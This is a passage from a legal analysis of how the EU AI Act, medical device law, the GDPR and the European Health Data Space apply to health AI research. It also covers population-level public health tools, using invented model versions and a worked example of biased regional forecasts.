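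Under the Act, a system reaches the market only when someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they charge for it. A single upload of a model by a university that sells nothing is probably not commercial. It might become commercial if the university offered paid support or released the model to attract customers for a spin-off company.

"Putting into service" has no such commercial condition. If the university sends the model directly to a hospital for use on patients, the university becomes a provider even if it doesn't charge. Uploading the model for anyone to download is not putting it into service, because the university is not supplying a particular deployer. Article 2(12) also excludes free and open-source systems, unless they fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules, or someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk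 systems.

If the university's description of the code presents the model as a research tool and clearly excludes clinical use, the university has a good case that the release is still part of its research. If the university instead invites doctors to "identify patients at risk", it has described a medical purpose. A company that turns the downloaded model into a product is that product's provider, whatever the university wrote.

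#### Routine use by a health authority

The exemption ends when a health authority adopts the model for everyday work. The provider is the university if it supplies the model under its own name, or the authority if it builds its own system from the public code. The model then counts as version B if it allocates home monitoring, or as version D if it only forecasts bed needs.

Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a research model that later proves commercially valuable loses its exemption retroactively, or can never be used outside research. Recital 25 supports neither result, because it ties the duties to the system's release. This suggests that honest research done before release remains lawful.

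The provider's duty to document its training data can still be a problem. If the researcher who cleaned the data has left without recording how, the authority may have to rebuild the model. A team that sees any chance of practical use should document its data from the first day, even though the Act does not require it to.

### Real-world testing under Article 60

Article 60 lets a provider test a high-risk system before meeting all the requirements for putting it on the market. Until July 2026 it covered only the uses listed in Annex III, so a team could test a prototype of version B this way but not one of version A. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council extended Article 60 to products under Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices.

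The main conditions, most of them set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, are as follows:

- The provider writes a testing plan covering the aims, methods, places, people, duration and monitoring, and sends it to the supervisory authority.
- The authority approves the test and the plan. If it does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law does not allow tacit approval.
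- The provider registers the test and receives an EU-wide identification number.
- The provider is established in the EU or has a legal representative there.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months, with one possible extension of six months.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output.

If hospitals take part, the provider must give them the instructions for use and sign an agreement with them on who is responsible for what, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*. For version C, that agreement should name the person who can switch the model off at night.

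Only the authorities and the Commission can see the registered information, unless the provider agrees to publish it. A research team should agree, because public registration makes it harder to leave an unwelcome result unreported and medical journals generally expect it for trials.

The time limit is awkward for a model that predicts admission within a year. If the team recruits patients for six months and ends the test at twelve, the last patients recruited will have only six months of follow-up. The team could switch the model off after recruitment and collect the remaining outcomes from hospital records. Lawmakers did not say whether such follow-up counts as testing, so the team should include it in the plan and have the authority approve it.

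#### Consent

*Article 61* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the provider to obtain informed consent before a person takes part. According to the copy of the article published by the German data protection firm DATUREX, people must be told that they can refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and how to ask for a prediction or decision to be reversed or disregarded. The provider dates and documents the consent and gives each person a copy.

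These rules are much harder to follow in public health research, where a trial may assign whole towns or clinics to different policies, than in a clinic where a doctor can talk to each patient. If a region wanted to compare two ways of allocating home monitoring, it would need consent from everyone the model scored, including those who did not get monitoring. The only exception in Article 60 is for law enforcement, where asking for consent would prevent the test, so low-risk public health trials would still need consent.

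#### When approval becomes necessary

Articles 60 and 61 have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But as with incident reports, the better reading is that teams do not need this approval until the high-risk rules start, in December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for medical devices. A device trial that starts in spring 2028 could still be running when the rules begin, so the team should design it to meet Article 60 from the start. The Commission also has to specify the detailed contents of the testing plan in implementing acts.

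### Clinical investigations under the MDR

The MDR has its own rules for studies that involve people and assess a device's safety or performance. These rules already apply, and they cover a trial in which doctors use version A. For a study meant to support certification, the sponsor applies to the member state, an ethics committee reviews the protocol, and participants give informed consent. Article 82 of the MDR sets lighter EU rules for studies with other aims, including many academic ones. Those studies still need ethics review and consent, and member states can add requirements. The IVDR has similar rules for performance studies of laboratory tests.

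Lawyers disagree about how these rules relate to the AI Act, though both sides rely on MDCG 2025-6, the joint guidance on AI medical devices. *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge*, an article by the law firm Osborne Clarke on the legal commentary site Mondaq, reports that clinical investigations typically count as real-world testing. Another Mondaq article, *EU new guidance on the interplay between medical device regulations*, interprets the guidance as leaving clinical investigations exclusively to the MDR and IVDR.

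The two readings were easier to reconcile when the guidance appeared in June 2025. Article 60 did not yet cover devices, so a clinical investigation could fall outside the research exclusion as real-world testing and still follow only device law. Since the amendment, Article 60 has covered devices, and it applies "without prejudice" to other law on testing such products. This most naturally means that device law continues to apply alongside Article 60.

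The definitions support this. The MDR expressly excludes investigational devices from its definition of putting into service, but the AI Act has no such general exception. Under that Act, real-world testing does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service if the conditions in Article 57 or Article 60 are met. A sponsor that followed only the MDR could therefore face the argument that it had put an uncertified high-risk system into service. One objection is that lawmakers cannot have wanted two approvals for one trial. A good authority would coordinate them, but nothing in the amended article requires it to.

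The team behind version A should therefore write one protocol that satisfies both laws and submit it under each. A single consent form can cover both if it explains how to have a score disregarded and includes the test's identification number.

The planned reform of device law could change this again by moving the MDR to Section B of Annex I. Article 60 would then no longer cover medical devices, and a new Article 60a would apply instead. Each member state could choose whether to allow real-world testing, but would first have to adopt its own framework for it. Those frameworks would have to keep the rules on consent and the time limit. Researchers running a trial in five countries might then have to follow five frameworks, or find that some of the countries have none.

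### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a controlled environment in which an authority supervises the development and testing of an AI system before release. Each member state must have at least one operating by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned, and may run it jointly with other countries. According to Flores Ceballos and colleagues, companies, hospitals and research institutions can submit systems.

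The provider and the authority agree on a sandbox plan, which can include real-world testing. If the provider keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaching the AI Act. The provider remains liable for any harm it causes. At the end, the authority issues a report that notified bodies must consider favourably, so taking part may speed up certification.

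A sandbox may also be the best place to discuss a trial that assigns whole clinics, because the authority agrees on safeguards for each project. It is uncertain how far the authority could relax the requirement for individual consent. The amended Article 57(5) requires the sandbox plan to incorporate the Article 60 testing plan "where applicable", and an authority could interpret this as including the consent rules.

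Access to sandboxes will probably be uneven. Flores Ceballos and colleagues expect methods, supervision and entry conditions to differ between countries. They also expect countries with smaller health systems to struggle with complex testing. They recommend shared evaluation criteria rather than more binding law. The AI Office may open an EU-level sandbox, but this sandbox will normally exclude medical devices. The European Data Protection Supervisor may open another for EU bodies, which the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control could use to test an outbreak model.

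#### Reusing personal data for public health

Article 59 allows a sandbox project to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The project must serve a substantial public interest in one of several areas, including public health, disease prevention and better health care systems. The data must be necessary to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymous or synthetic data must be inadequate. The provider must keep the data in an isolated environment and delete them when it leaves the sandbox or the retention period ends.

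Another condition, which WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) describes as particularly challenging, is that the processing must not lead to measures or decisions that affect the people in the data. A team could use old hospital records under Article 59 to check whether version B misses patients from a minority group. It could not then offer those patients a place on the programme on the basis of that check, even if it showed that they needed one.

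The link to the high-risk requirements also limits who can use Article 59. Version D serves public health as directly as any system the article lists, but it is not high-risk, so its developer has no such requirements to meet. On a literal reading, the developer could not rely on the article and would need another legal basis for processing the records used in Version D's forecasts.

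## Getting health data for public health research

A research project that is exempt from the AI Act must still obtain its data lawfully. Version C, the heart failure model used only in a university study, is trained on the records of 50,000 former patients. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to those records whatever the model's status under the AI Act. From March 2029, the research team can also request records through the European Health Data Space (EHDS), Regulation (EU) 2025/327.

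### Grounds for using health records

The GDPR prohibits using health data unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies. A research team also needs a legal ground under Article 6, which for a public university will often be a task in the public interest.

Article 9(2)(i) covers uses necessary for public health, such as protection against serious cross-border threats. A health authority tracing the contacts of measles patients would rely on it. Article 9(2)(j) covers scientific research and statistics, so the university developing version C would rely on that exception. If the authority later reused its measles records to study how well a vaccine works, it would normally need the research exception.

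Both exceptions also require a basis in EU or national law that includes specific safeguards, and Article 9(4) lets member states add conditions for health data. One country may therefore require patients' consent where another accepts an ethics committee's approval. *Interoperability Framework of the European Health Data Space for the Secondary Use* (Hussein, Gyrard and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that linked data bodies in countries including Finland, France and Germany. The participants differed greatly in the data they could offer, their legal basis for offering it, and their response to misuse.

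Patients may have to consent to take part in a trial before doctors use version C's scores in their care, even though the university relies on the research exception to process their records.

### Safeguards and impact assessments

Article 89 of the GDPR requires researchers to protect the people in their data, above all by using no more personal data than they need. If anonymous data would serve the purpose, researchers must use it. Otherwise they will usually work with pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each name and someone else keeps the key. The GDPR generally still applies to this data, because the key can link it back to patients.

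In return, researchers can keep data for longer than other users can, and national law can limit patients' rights to access or correct their data, or to object to its use, where those rights would seriously impair the research.

Like the health authority using version B, the team will almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, the assessment must describe and justify the processing, assess the risks to patients and set out measures to address them. If a high risk remains, the team must consult the data protection authority before processing the data.

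Suppose a researcher could recognise a neighbour from her age, village and rare diagnosis. Deleting the village would reduce that risk, but the team could then no longer check whether the model misses patients who live far from a hospital. Replacing the village with a distance band, such as 20 to 40 kilometres, would keep most of the information needed for that check.

### Permitted and banned purposes under the EHDS

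The European Union created the EHDS partly to replace these differing national rules on secondary use, which means using health data for purposes other than the care of the person concerned. Hospitals, registries, insurers and other data holders will have to supply data when a national health data access body approves an application. Member states will no longer be able to require patients' consent for this, but they can add safeguards for some categories, such as genetic data.

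Article 53 allows health data to be used for six purposes. Only public bodies, or others working on their behalf, can use the first three: public health, policymaking and official statistics. Anyone can apply for the other three: teaching, scientific research, and using other patients' data to improve care. Version C fits scientific research, which expressly includes training, testing and evaluating algorithms. An authority building version D, the regional forecasts for planning beds, could apply under policymaking.

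Under the EHDS, research has a broad meaning that includes privately funded product development. The company behind version A, the model for doctors, could therefore get data as a researcher, even though the AI Act's exemption for systems built only for scientific research would not cover its product.

Article 54 prohibits several uses of the data:

- decisions that harm a person or group and have legal, social, economic or similarly significant effects;
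- decisions about job offers, worse terms for goods or services, or exclusion from insurance or credit;
- advertising and marketing;
- developing harmful products, such as tobacco or addictive services;
- activities that conflict with ethical rules in national law.

The first ban should not cover ordinary public health planning, because almost every decision about scarce resources leaves some group with less, and the EHDS expressly permits health policymaking. If version D forecasts falling demand in one region and the authority closes a ward there, residents could still argue that the authority used their data to harm them as a group. That argument would be stronger against an authority that singled out a group for worse care.

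The EHDS ban on excluding people from insurance applies only to the use of data obtained through a permit. If the university publishes version C and an insurer runs it on its own applicants' medical questionnaires, the ban does not apply, and the applicants would have to rely on the AI Act's rules on insurance pricing for protection.

### From application to permit

The university's application must explain the purpose and expected benefit, the data and period it needs, its safeguards, and why anonymous data would not be enough. It must also identify everyone who will have access and show a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. The EHDS supplies the safeguards that Article 9 of the GDPR requires.

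| Step | Standard limit | Limit with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Access body decides on a complete application | 3 months | 6 months |
| Hospitals supply the data | 3 months | 6 months |
| Access body prepares the data and opens access | 2 months | Longer if the body says so |
| Total | 8 months | 14 months or more |

Public bodies with a public health mandate get a decision within two months, or three with an extension, when they apply for one of the first three purposes. A simplified procedure exists for data held by a "trusted" institution, but it is not necessarily faster, because the institution has two months to assess the application and the access body has another two to decide.

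A team that wants records from several countries can submit one application. Each country's access body still decides on access to its own data. It may recognise another body's permit but does not have to. The university could therefore get Danish records and be refused Belgian ones for the same study.

If the team only needs totals, it can submit a health data request. The access body does the calculation and returns anonymous statistics, such as monthly heart failure admissions by region. These statistics would be enough to check version D's past forecasts, but not to train version C, which needs individual records.

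### Working in the secure environment

The team must work in a secure processing environment and cannot transfer patient records to its own computers. The environment lets only the people listed in the permit see the data, and it logs what they do. Under the GDPR, the university is the controller for this work and the access body is its processor, so the university remains responsible for the impact assessment even though it does not run the environment.

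Researchers may download only non-personal data, and the access body checks each download. The EHDS does not specify how to check a trained model. A formula with 30 coefficients fitted to 50,000 patients reveals almost nothing about any of them. But some methods make predictions by comparing a new patient with stored records, so exporting the model would mean exporting the records. Large neural networks can also memorise parts of their training data. Researchers should ask the access body which tests it requires before they choose a method, because they might otherwise build a model that they cannot export.

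A permit also suits old records better than the live ones a silent trial needs. The EHDS still lets researchers make agreements directly with data holders, so the team would probably arrange such a trial with the hospital under the GDPR.

### When patients opt out

Under Article 71, people can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. An opt-out does not affect permits that an access body has already issued. This keeps the research data stable, but a patient who opts out the day after the university gets its permit may remain in the study for years. A permit can last up to ten years and can be extended once by up to ten more.

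Opt-outs can make the data less representative. Suppose the 50,000 records include 2,000 patients from an ethnic minority, and 20% of them opt out, compared with 5% of everyone else. The team would lose 400 of the 2,000 minority patients, the group for which it already had too few cases. It might overlook this because it would still receive 47,200 records, a loss of less than 6% overall.

Member states may allow access to the data of people who have opted out, but only by public health bodies, others entrusted with public health tasks, and those working for a public authority. The purpose must be one of the first three in Article 53 or research for important reasons of public interest, and there must be no other timely and effective way to get the data. A university acting on its own initiative would not normally qualify, but it might if the health ministry commissioned the study.

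### Publishing results and reporting findings

The university must publish its results within 18 months of finishing its work in the secure environment, and the published results may contain only anonymous data. The access body can extend this deadline, for example for a journal article. It must also publish applications, permits and refusals, so outsiders will be able to see who is training algorithms on health data and why.

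The publication duty is weakened by the lack of a fine for failing to publish, although fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover for banned uses or attempts to identify patients, and €10 million or 2% for some other breaches. The access body could still exclude the university from EHDS data for up to five years if it did not publish. That may be enough to make a research group that depends on access publish its results, but it would matter less to a company that has finished its model and would rather not publish poor results.

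Users must also tell the access body about any significant finding about a patient's health. The access body informs the hospital, which passes the finding to the patient or their doctor under national law. It is unclear whether a high score from an untested model counts as one. Reporting every high score would alarm many people who are not ill, so the team should agree on a threshold with the access body and the ethics committee.

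### What is ready in 2026

The main dates are all in the EHDS regulation:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | Deadline for member states to name their access bodies, and for the Commission to adopt application templates and security requirements |
| 26 March 2029 | Secondary-use rules start for most data, including health records, reimbursement claims and disease registries |
| 26 March 2031 | Rules start for genetic data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and data on social, environmental and behavioural influences on health |

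The two-year gap between the last two dates could delay research on fairness. From 2029, the university could request hospital records to train version C, but it might have to wait until 2031 for the income data it needs to check whether the model works equally well for poorer patients.

TEHDAS2, a European project that helps countries prepare for the EHDS, has written guidance for access bodies on permitted and prohibited purposes. The guidance is not binding and does not represent the Commission's view. A team that starts in 2026 therefore still has to comply with the GDPR and national law, and needs either an agreement with each data holder or a permit from a national body, if its country already has such a body.

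### Using sensitive data to detect bias

To test version C for bias against an ethnic minority, the team needs data on ethnicity, which is a special category of data under the GDPR, as health data is. Age, sex and income are not special category data, but the team would combine them with health records, which are.

The AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems a specific legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as health data, to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved this basis to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Article 4a already applies, so providers can rely on it before the high-risk rules start.

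The processing must be strictly necessary, and the bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The provider or deployer must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be effective enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect the data, including through pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality.
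- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

Article 4a adds little for most research teams, because testing a health model for bias is normally part of the research and the GDPR's research exception can cover it. An authority that runs version D as a routine service may not be doing research, so Article 4a is more useful to it if it wants to check whether its forecasts are worse for areas with large minority populations.

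Article 4a permits the use of data but does not require a hospital to collect or share them. If the hospital never recorded ethnicity, the team has no ethnicity data to test. The article's conditions also fit research poorly. Two universities may be unable to pool their records if each counts as an "other party", and prompt deletion could prevent anyone from repeating the analysis. Using an access body's secure environment is less of a problem, since there is a good argument that a processor acting on the team's instructions is not another party.

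A team whose project is exempt from the AI Act may be unable to use Article 4a. Read literally, the Act cannot provide a legal basis for testing a system to which it does not apply. For systems still in development, this reading would defeat the article's purpose, because providers need to look for bias before release and, according to recital 9, the legal basis should help them prepare for the high-risk requirements. A team developing a product therefore has a good case for using Article 4a even while the development exemption covers its work.

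The case is weaker for version C if it will only ever be used for science, because the university will never need to prepare for the high-risk requirements and already has the research exception. The university could still argue that lawmakers meant to spare researchers duties without denying them permissions. But it would be safer to rely on the research exception and treat the six conditions as good practice where they do not obstruct the study. Data protection authorities would probably welcome this, since they called for strict limits on using sensitive data to detect bias, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

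### The proposed definition of scientific research

The GDPR's articles do not define scientific research. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a definition in a separate bill, the Digital Omnibus, which had not become law by early December 2026. The law firm William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package* explains that the bill would also confirm that reusing personal data for research is automatically compatible with the original purpose. The GDPR already suggests this, so the change would mainly save researchers from having to argue it. The EU's data protection authorities supported both changes, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

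According to *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026), the Commission's definition of scientific research covers technological development and allows a commercial aim. It also requires research to contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways, to aim to benefit society, and to follow ethical standards. The two members of the European Parliament leading the work have since proposed opposing definitions. Aura Salla's follows the OECD's model for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand's limits research to autonomous work in the public interest and drops the sentence on commercial aims. Kaljurand's definition could create difficulties for a university that develops version C with a company.

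Other amendments concern AI directly. Some would confirm that training and testing AI can be research, while others would exclude AI development from what counts as research. If the exclusion passed, the university might have to find another GDPR exception for training version C, even though the EHDS expressly treats training algorithms as research.

The Council has also changed its approach to the definition. An early 2026 draft appeared to drop it, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and that position seems to include a definition again. The research association Science Europe welcomed this progress in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* on 27 November, but asked for changes to the definition, including that it recognise studies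 that test whether earlier results can be reproduced. This recognition would help a team that only wants to repeat version C's evaluation at another hospital.

White reported in October, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations between the institutions cannot start until Parliament agrees its own position. For now, the university should plan under the current GDPR and record why its project counts as research, including its scientific question, methods and plans to publish.

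### What a data permit does not check

Suppose the university meets every GDPR and EHDS requirement, but version C, like version A, misses a larger share of admissions in a minority group than in the majority. The university can still lawfully publish the model, because data law regulates how the team obtained and used the records much more than it regulates the model's quality.

| Question about version C | GDPR | EHDS |
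|---|---|---|
| Who may use the records, and for what? | Legal ground and defined purpose | Permit with named users and a permitted purpose |
| How does the team protect patients' privacy? | Safeguards and impact assessment | Secure environment and checks on downloads |
| Do the data represent the intended patients? | No specific rule for training data | Quality label for some data sets, but no minimum standard |
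| Are the predictions accurate? | Personal data must be accurate, but no required test of the model | No required test |
| Does the model work equally well for different groups? | General duty of fairness, but no required comparison | No required comparison |
| Can others see how the team built the model? | Records of data processing | Published results, but no technical file |

The quality label comes closest to the AI Act's requirements. Data sets created with public funding must have one, and it covers completeness, accuracy, representativeness and any examination for bias. The Commission must take account of the AI Act's rules on training data when it designs the label. But a data set that meets none of the quality criteria will still be available with the lowest rating. The label also does not describe any model trained on the data.

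The duty to minimise data can make a model harder to test. An access body may approve only the records needed to train version C and leave out ethnicity or the extra minority patients needed for a reliable comparison. The team should therefore include its tests for each patient group in the first application and explain how many cases they require. If it discovers the need later, it will have to ask to amend the permit.

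## Sorting population-level uses that the high-risk categories leave out

Data protection law and the EHDS do not require testing of whether a health model works, and the AI Act sets requirements for data quality and accuracy only for high-risk systems. Most of the AI that public health agencies use to monitor, forecast and plan for whole populations is not high-risk. Version D, a model that forecasts hospital bed needs by region, is typical because it is not a medical device and Annex III does not list its use.

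### Seven uses and what would make them high-risk

The table classifies each tool in its usual form. The closest examples in the Commission's draft guidelines concern wildfires, floods and home care, so several rows rely on analogy.

| Use | Status | Reason | What would change the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak detection | Not high-risk | It looks for unusual patterns, not for illness in a particular patient | It decides when or where to send an emergency team |
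| Epidemic forecasting | Not high-risk | It predicts the number of cases in a population | It predicts the course of illness in named patients for their doctors |
| Contact tracing | Depends on the task | Finding and calling contacts is not a listed use | It estimates a person's infection risk to guide their care, or decides who gets a scarce test |
| Vaccine allocation between regions | Not high-risk | The recipients are regions | It ranks people for vaccination |
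| Screening-programme design | Not high-risk | It helps to set one age range and interval for everyone | It checks whether individuals are eligible |
| Health-needs mapping | Not high-risk | It describes areas | An area's score helps decide whether a resident gets a service |
| AI-written evidence reviews | Not high-risk | It summarises studies | It recommends treatment for a particular patient |

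Outbreak detection comes closest to point 5(d), the entry on emergencies. The European Commission excludes systems that look for signs of a disaster before anyone calls for help, including those that scan social media for new topics. But it counts a wildfire tool as high-risk if it triggers the dispatch of firefighters or clearly recommends where to station staff. An early-warning system that sends out mobile medical teams during an epidemic would probably be high-risk for the same reason, if national law recognises those teams as an emergency service. The Act does not apply to software that an agency uses only for national security, for example to screen for biological threats, as van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot point out in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (2024)*.

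Contact tracing is harder to classify because it concerns identified people. Software that estimates from someone's contacts and symptoms whether they are infected is probably a medical device that a notified body must assess. Point 5(a), on public services, covers a tool that a health authority uses to ration tests but not one that selects people for quarantine, since quarantine is neither a benefit nor a service. A health authority could therefore use AI to help decide whose liberty to restrict without using a high-risk system, as long as the software is not a medical device and has no border or law enforcement purpose. The GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions would still apply.

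The provider of an AI system that allocates vaccines between regions has the better case that point 5(a) does not cover it. The Commission describes the services in this entry as ones that individuals apply for or receive, and it excludes systems that assess only companies' claims. A patient group could still argue that the entry applies, because only its first half, on eligibility, refers to "natural persons". The second half covers AI used to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" services, and a system that halves a region's vaccine supply reduces a service in the ordinary sense.

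In screening, the same product can be used both for planning and for decisions about individuals. An AI system that compares the effects of starting breast screening at 45 or at 50 only informs a policy. If it then searches health records for women who meet the chosen criteria, it evaluates eligibility and is high-risk. The shift to individual decisions is less visible when a separate system uses a district's score from a needs map to decide whether a resident gets home care. The Commission would then probably assess the two systems together, as it does when a product is split into modules.

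An AI-written evidence review can influence a country's vaccination policy, but probably only a transparency rule applies to it. Under Article 50(4), a body that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. Disclosure would not reveal that the model had missed a trial or invented a result. *The Emergence of AI in Public Health Is Calling for Operational Ethics* (Chassang, Béranger and Rial-Sebbag, 2025) warns that generative AI can present such errors convincingly to users who do not examine them critically.

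### Why regional plans fall outside both routes

The product route takes its scope from device law, which applies a test of benefit to individual patients. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that Article 6(1) does not extend product law to products it did not already cover, so planning tools outside device law cannot become high-risk through this route.

Experts differ in how they apply the test for individual benefit. *Interpreting the EU Artificial Intelligence Act for the Health Sector* (van Oirschot and Ooms, 2022) discusses a model that predicts readmissions of heart disease patients so that managers can plan intensive care capacity. It considers the model a class I medical device because it predicts disease, whereas MDCG's guidance suggests that version D is not a device. If the model is a device, its manufacturer has to comply with the MDR, but the result under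 the AI Act is the same either way because class I software of this kind needs no notified body.

Annex III mostly lists decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, a job or an insurance policy. Point 2 is an exception because it covers safety components in infrastructure such as the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, where a failure can harm thousands of people whom no system has assessed. Lawmakers therefore regulated collective harm in some sectors, but they did not include health services in point 2.

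Van Oirschot and Ooms found only one health use in Annex III of the Commission's 2021 proposal, the dispatch of emergency services. When lawmakers later expanded the list, they added health insurance, emergency patient triage and eligibility for healthcare services, all of which concern individuals.

This focus on individuals suits clinical care better than public health. Chassang and colleagues write that public health often involves trade-offs between individual and collective interests. A decision that is good for most people can be unfair to one group.

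The AI Act can therefore treat two stages of the same programme differently. Version B is high-risk because a health authority uses it to decide which patients get home monitoring. If a ministry used a model like version D to decide how many home-monitoring places each region receives, that model would not be high-risk. A patient in a region with too few places could be refused a place even if version B worked perfectly.

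How the ministry connects the two models also matters. If the regional forecast automatically set the number of places in version B, the Commission might treat both as one high-risk system. If an official read the forecast and set regional quotas in a budget, its link to any individual decision would be much weaker, although the patient would still be refused.

### Equal need, unequal supplies

*Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance*, a narrative review, lists delayed reporting and under-detection of cases among the weaknesses of traditional surveillance. A model trained on surveillance data can inherit both weaknesses.

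In an invented example, the developer of version D adapts it for a respiratory epidemic. Two regions, North and South, each have 100 people who need treatment. North has few testing sites and confirms 20 of its cases, while South confirms 50. The model is trained on confirmed cases and predicts 20 and 50 again for the following week. The ministry has 200 courses of treatment, enough for everyone, and divides them in proportion to the forecast. Doctors can prescribe the treatment from symptoms alone, without a positive test.

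| Region | True cases | Confirmed and forecast cases | Share of supplies | Courses received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 20 | 29% | 57 | 43 patients go without |
| South | 100 | 50 | 71% | 143 | 43 courses left over |

North's share is its confirmed cases divided by the total:

(100 × 0.20) ÷ (100 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.50) = 20 ÷ 70 = 29%

Because both regions have the same number of true cases, the shares depend only on how well each region detects illness. They would be the same if each region had 1,000 cases instead of 100.

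The error can grow if the supplies include test kits. South would receive more kits and find more of its cases, while North would find fewer. If North confirmed 15 cases in the next round and South confirmed 60, North's share would fall to 20%, even though the regions' needs were still equal. A model retrained on the new figures would estimate North's need as even lower.

### The duties that would have exposed the error

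A simple accuracy test would not reveal the problem. If the regions confirm 20 and 50 cases, as the model predicted, the provider could truthfully report zero error even though 43 patients in North went without treatment.

The data governance rules in Article 10 would be more useful. The provider would have to state what it assumes its data measure, including that it was using confirmed cases to represent people who need treatment. It would also have to check the data for biases and gaps, and comparing testing rates would probably have been enough to alert it to the problem.

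The accuracy duty in Article 15 would help if the provider chose metrics that suit the system's intended purpose and justified that choice, as Article 9 and Annex IV require. The purpose here is to match supplies to need, so the provider would have to compare the forecasts with an independent estimate of need. Article 15's rule on feedback loops would also be relevant to the second round if the model kept learning from new figures.

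Epidemiologists can make such an estimate by comparing two lists of patients, a method called capture-recapture. They multiply the sizes of the two lists and divide by the number of people on both. Suppose North's clinics list 25 people they treated for the illness, 5 of whom also had a positive test. The estimate is 20 × 25 ÷ 5, or 100 cases. If South's clinics list 40 people, 20 of whom had a positive test, its estimate is 50 × 40 ÷ 20, also 100.

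Only 5 people are on both of North's lists, so one more or one fewer would change the estimate to 83 or 125. The method also assumes that being on one list does not affect a person's chance of being on the other. People who live far from a doctor may be missing from both, which would make the estimate too low. But even a rough estimate would show that 20 confirmed cases in North and 50 in South were a poor guide to need.

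None of these duties applies to the model, because it is not high-risk. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot note that national health authorities increasingly put their own software for predicting the spread of disease into service. The duties do not apply to that software either, for the same reason, and no rule in the AI Act would require an authority to compare confirmed cases with true ones.

### How real systems have performed

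The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's agency for infectious diseases, developed a tool called epitweetr to find early signs of health threats on Twitter, now X. The tool used machine learning to identify the places posts referred to, and sent alerts when a topic became unusually common. Espinosa, Wijermans and colleagues (2022), in *Epitweetr*, compared it with manual monitoring of tweets in October and November 2020.

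Epitweetr detected 78.6% of the relevant events, compared with 47.9% for manual monitoring. For 16 events that both methods found, it was faster by a median of about two days. But 74.6% of its signals were correct, compared with 97.9% for manual monitoring. By a broader measure in the same study, only 3.0% of Epitweetr's signals were correct. Its accuracy in assigning posts to countries was 30.1%.

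Those results are good enough for a tool that shows an analyst where to look, but they would be alarming if a ministry used the same locations to decide where to send vaccines. The tool also depended on a private company's data, and free access to that data ended in 2023.

ECDC also supported the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined weekly forecasts from many research teams. In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (2023), Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues evaluated a year of forecasts for 32 countries. The combined forecast performed better than 83% of the individual models for cases and 91% for deaths. Its accuracy for deaths remained stable up to four weeks ahead, but its accuracy for cases declined over longer horizons. Planners who order supplies a month in advance need published evaluations like this one to know how far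 ahead they can rely on each forecast.

Google Flu Trends is the best-known failure in this field. Google used search queries to estimate flu activity in the United States and later in other countries, including several in Europe. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that Google's American estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Official figures that were three weeks old matched current flu levels better than Google's estimates did.

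Lazer and colleagues suggest that changes to Google's search engine partly caused the problem. If it suggests flu-related terms to more users, searches for flu can rise without an increase in illness. A provider with a duty to monitor accuracy after release should have noticed the problem within a season. Outside researchers could show this because the American health authorities published independent figures, which North and South lack in the example.

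### Whether the omission matters

van Oirschot and Ooms, who wrote their report for Health Action International, argue that planning and staffing systems can have a major effect on population health if hospitals use them widely, because they influence how resources are distributed. The 43 untreated patients in North illustrate the point. They would probably never learn that a model had played a part. The ministry would not have to notify them or explain the decision, and the EU database of high-risk systems would not list the model. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a supervisory authority about a suspected breach of the Act, but the faulty forecast would not be a breach.

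Population-level tools have an advisory role, but that is a weak reason for leaving them off Annex III. *Executive decision support for managing AI risk in public health*, a guide for health leaders, recommends that epidemiologists review outbreak alerts and that leaders keep the final decision. But an analyst, like the doctors who use version A, can dismiss a false alarm more easily than notice a case the tool never flagged. Human involvement also does not take a use off Annex III if it is already listed there.

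A better argument rests on existing public law. *Mapping the regulatory landscape for artificial intelligence in health* identifies 141 binding policies that apply to AI in healthcare and population health in the EU and ten European countries, and concludes that they already form a baseline framework. Parliaments also approve health budgets, and courts can review ministries' decisions.

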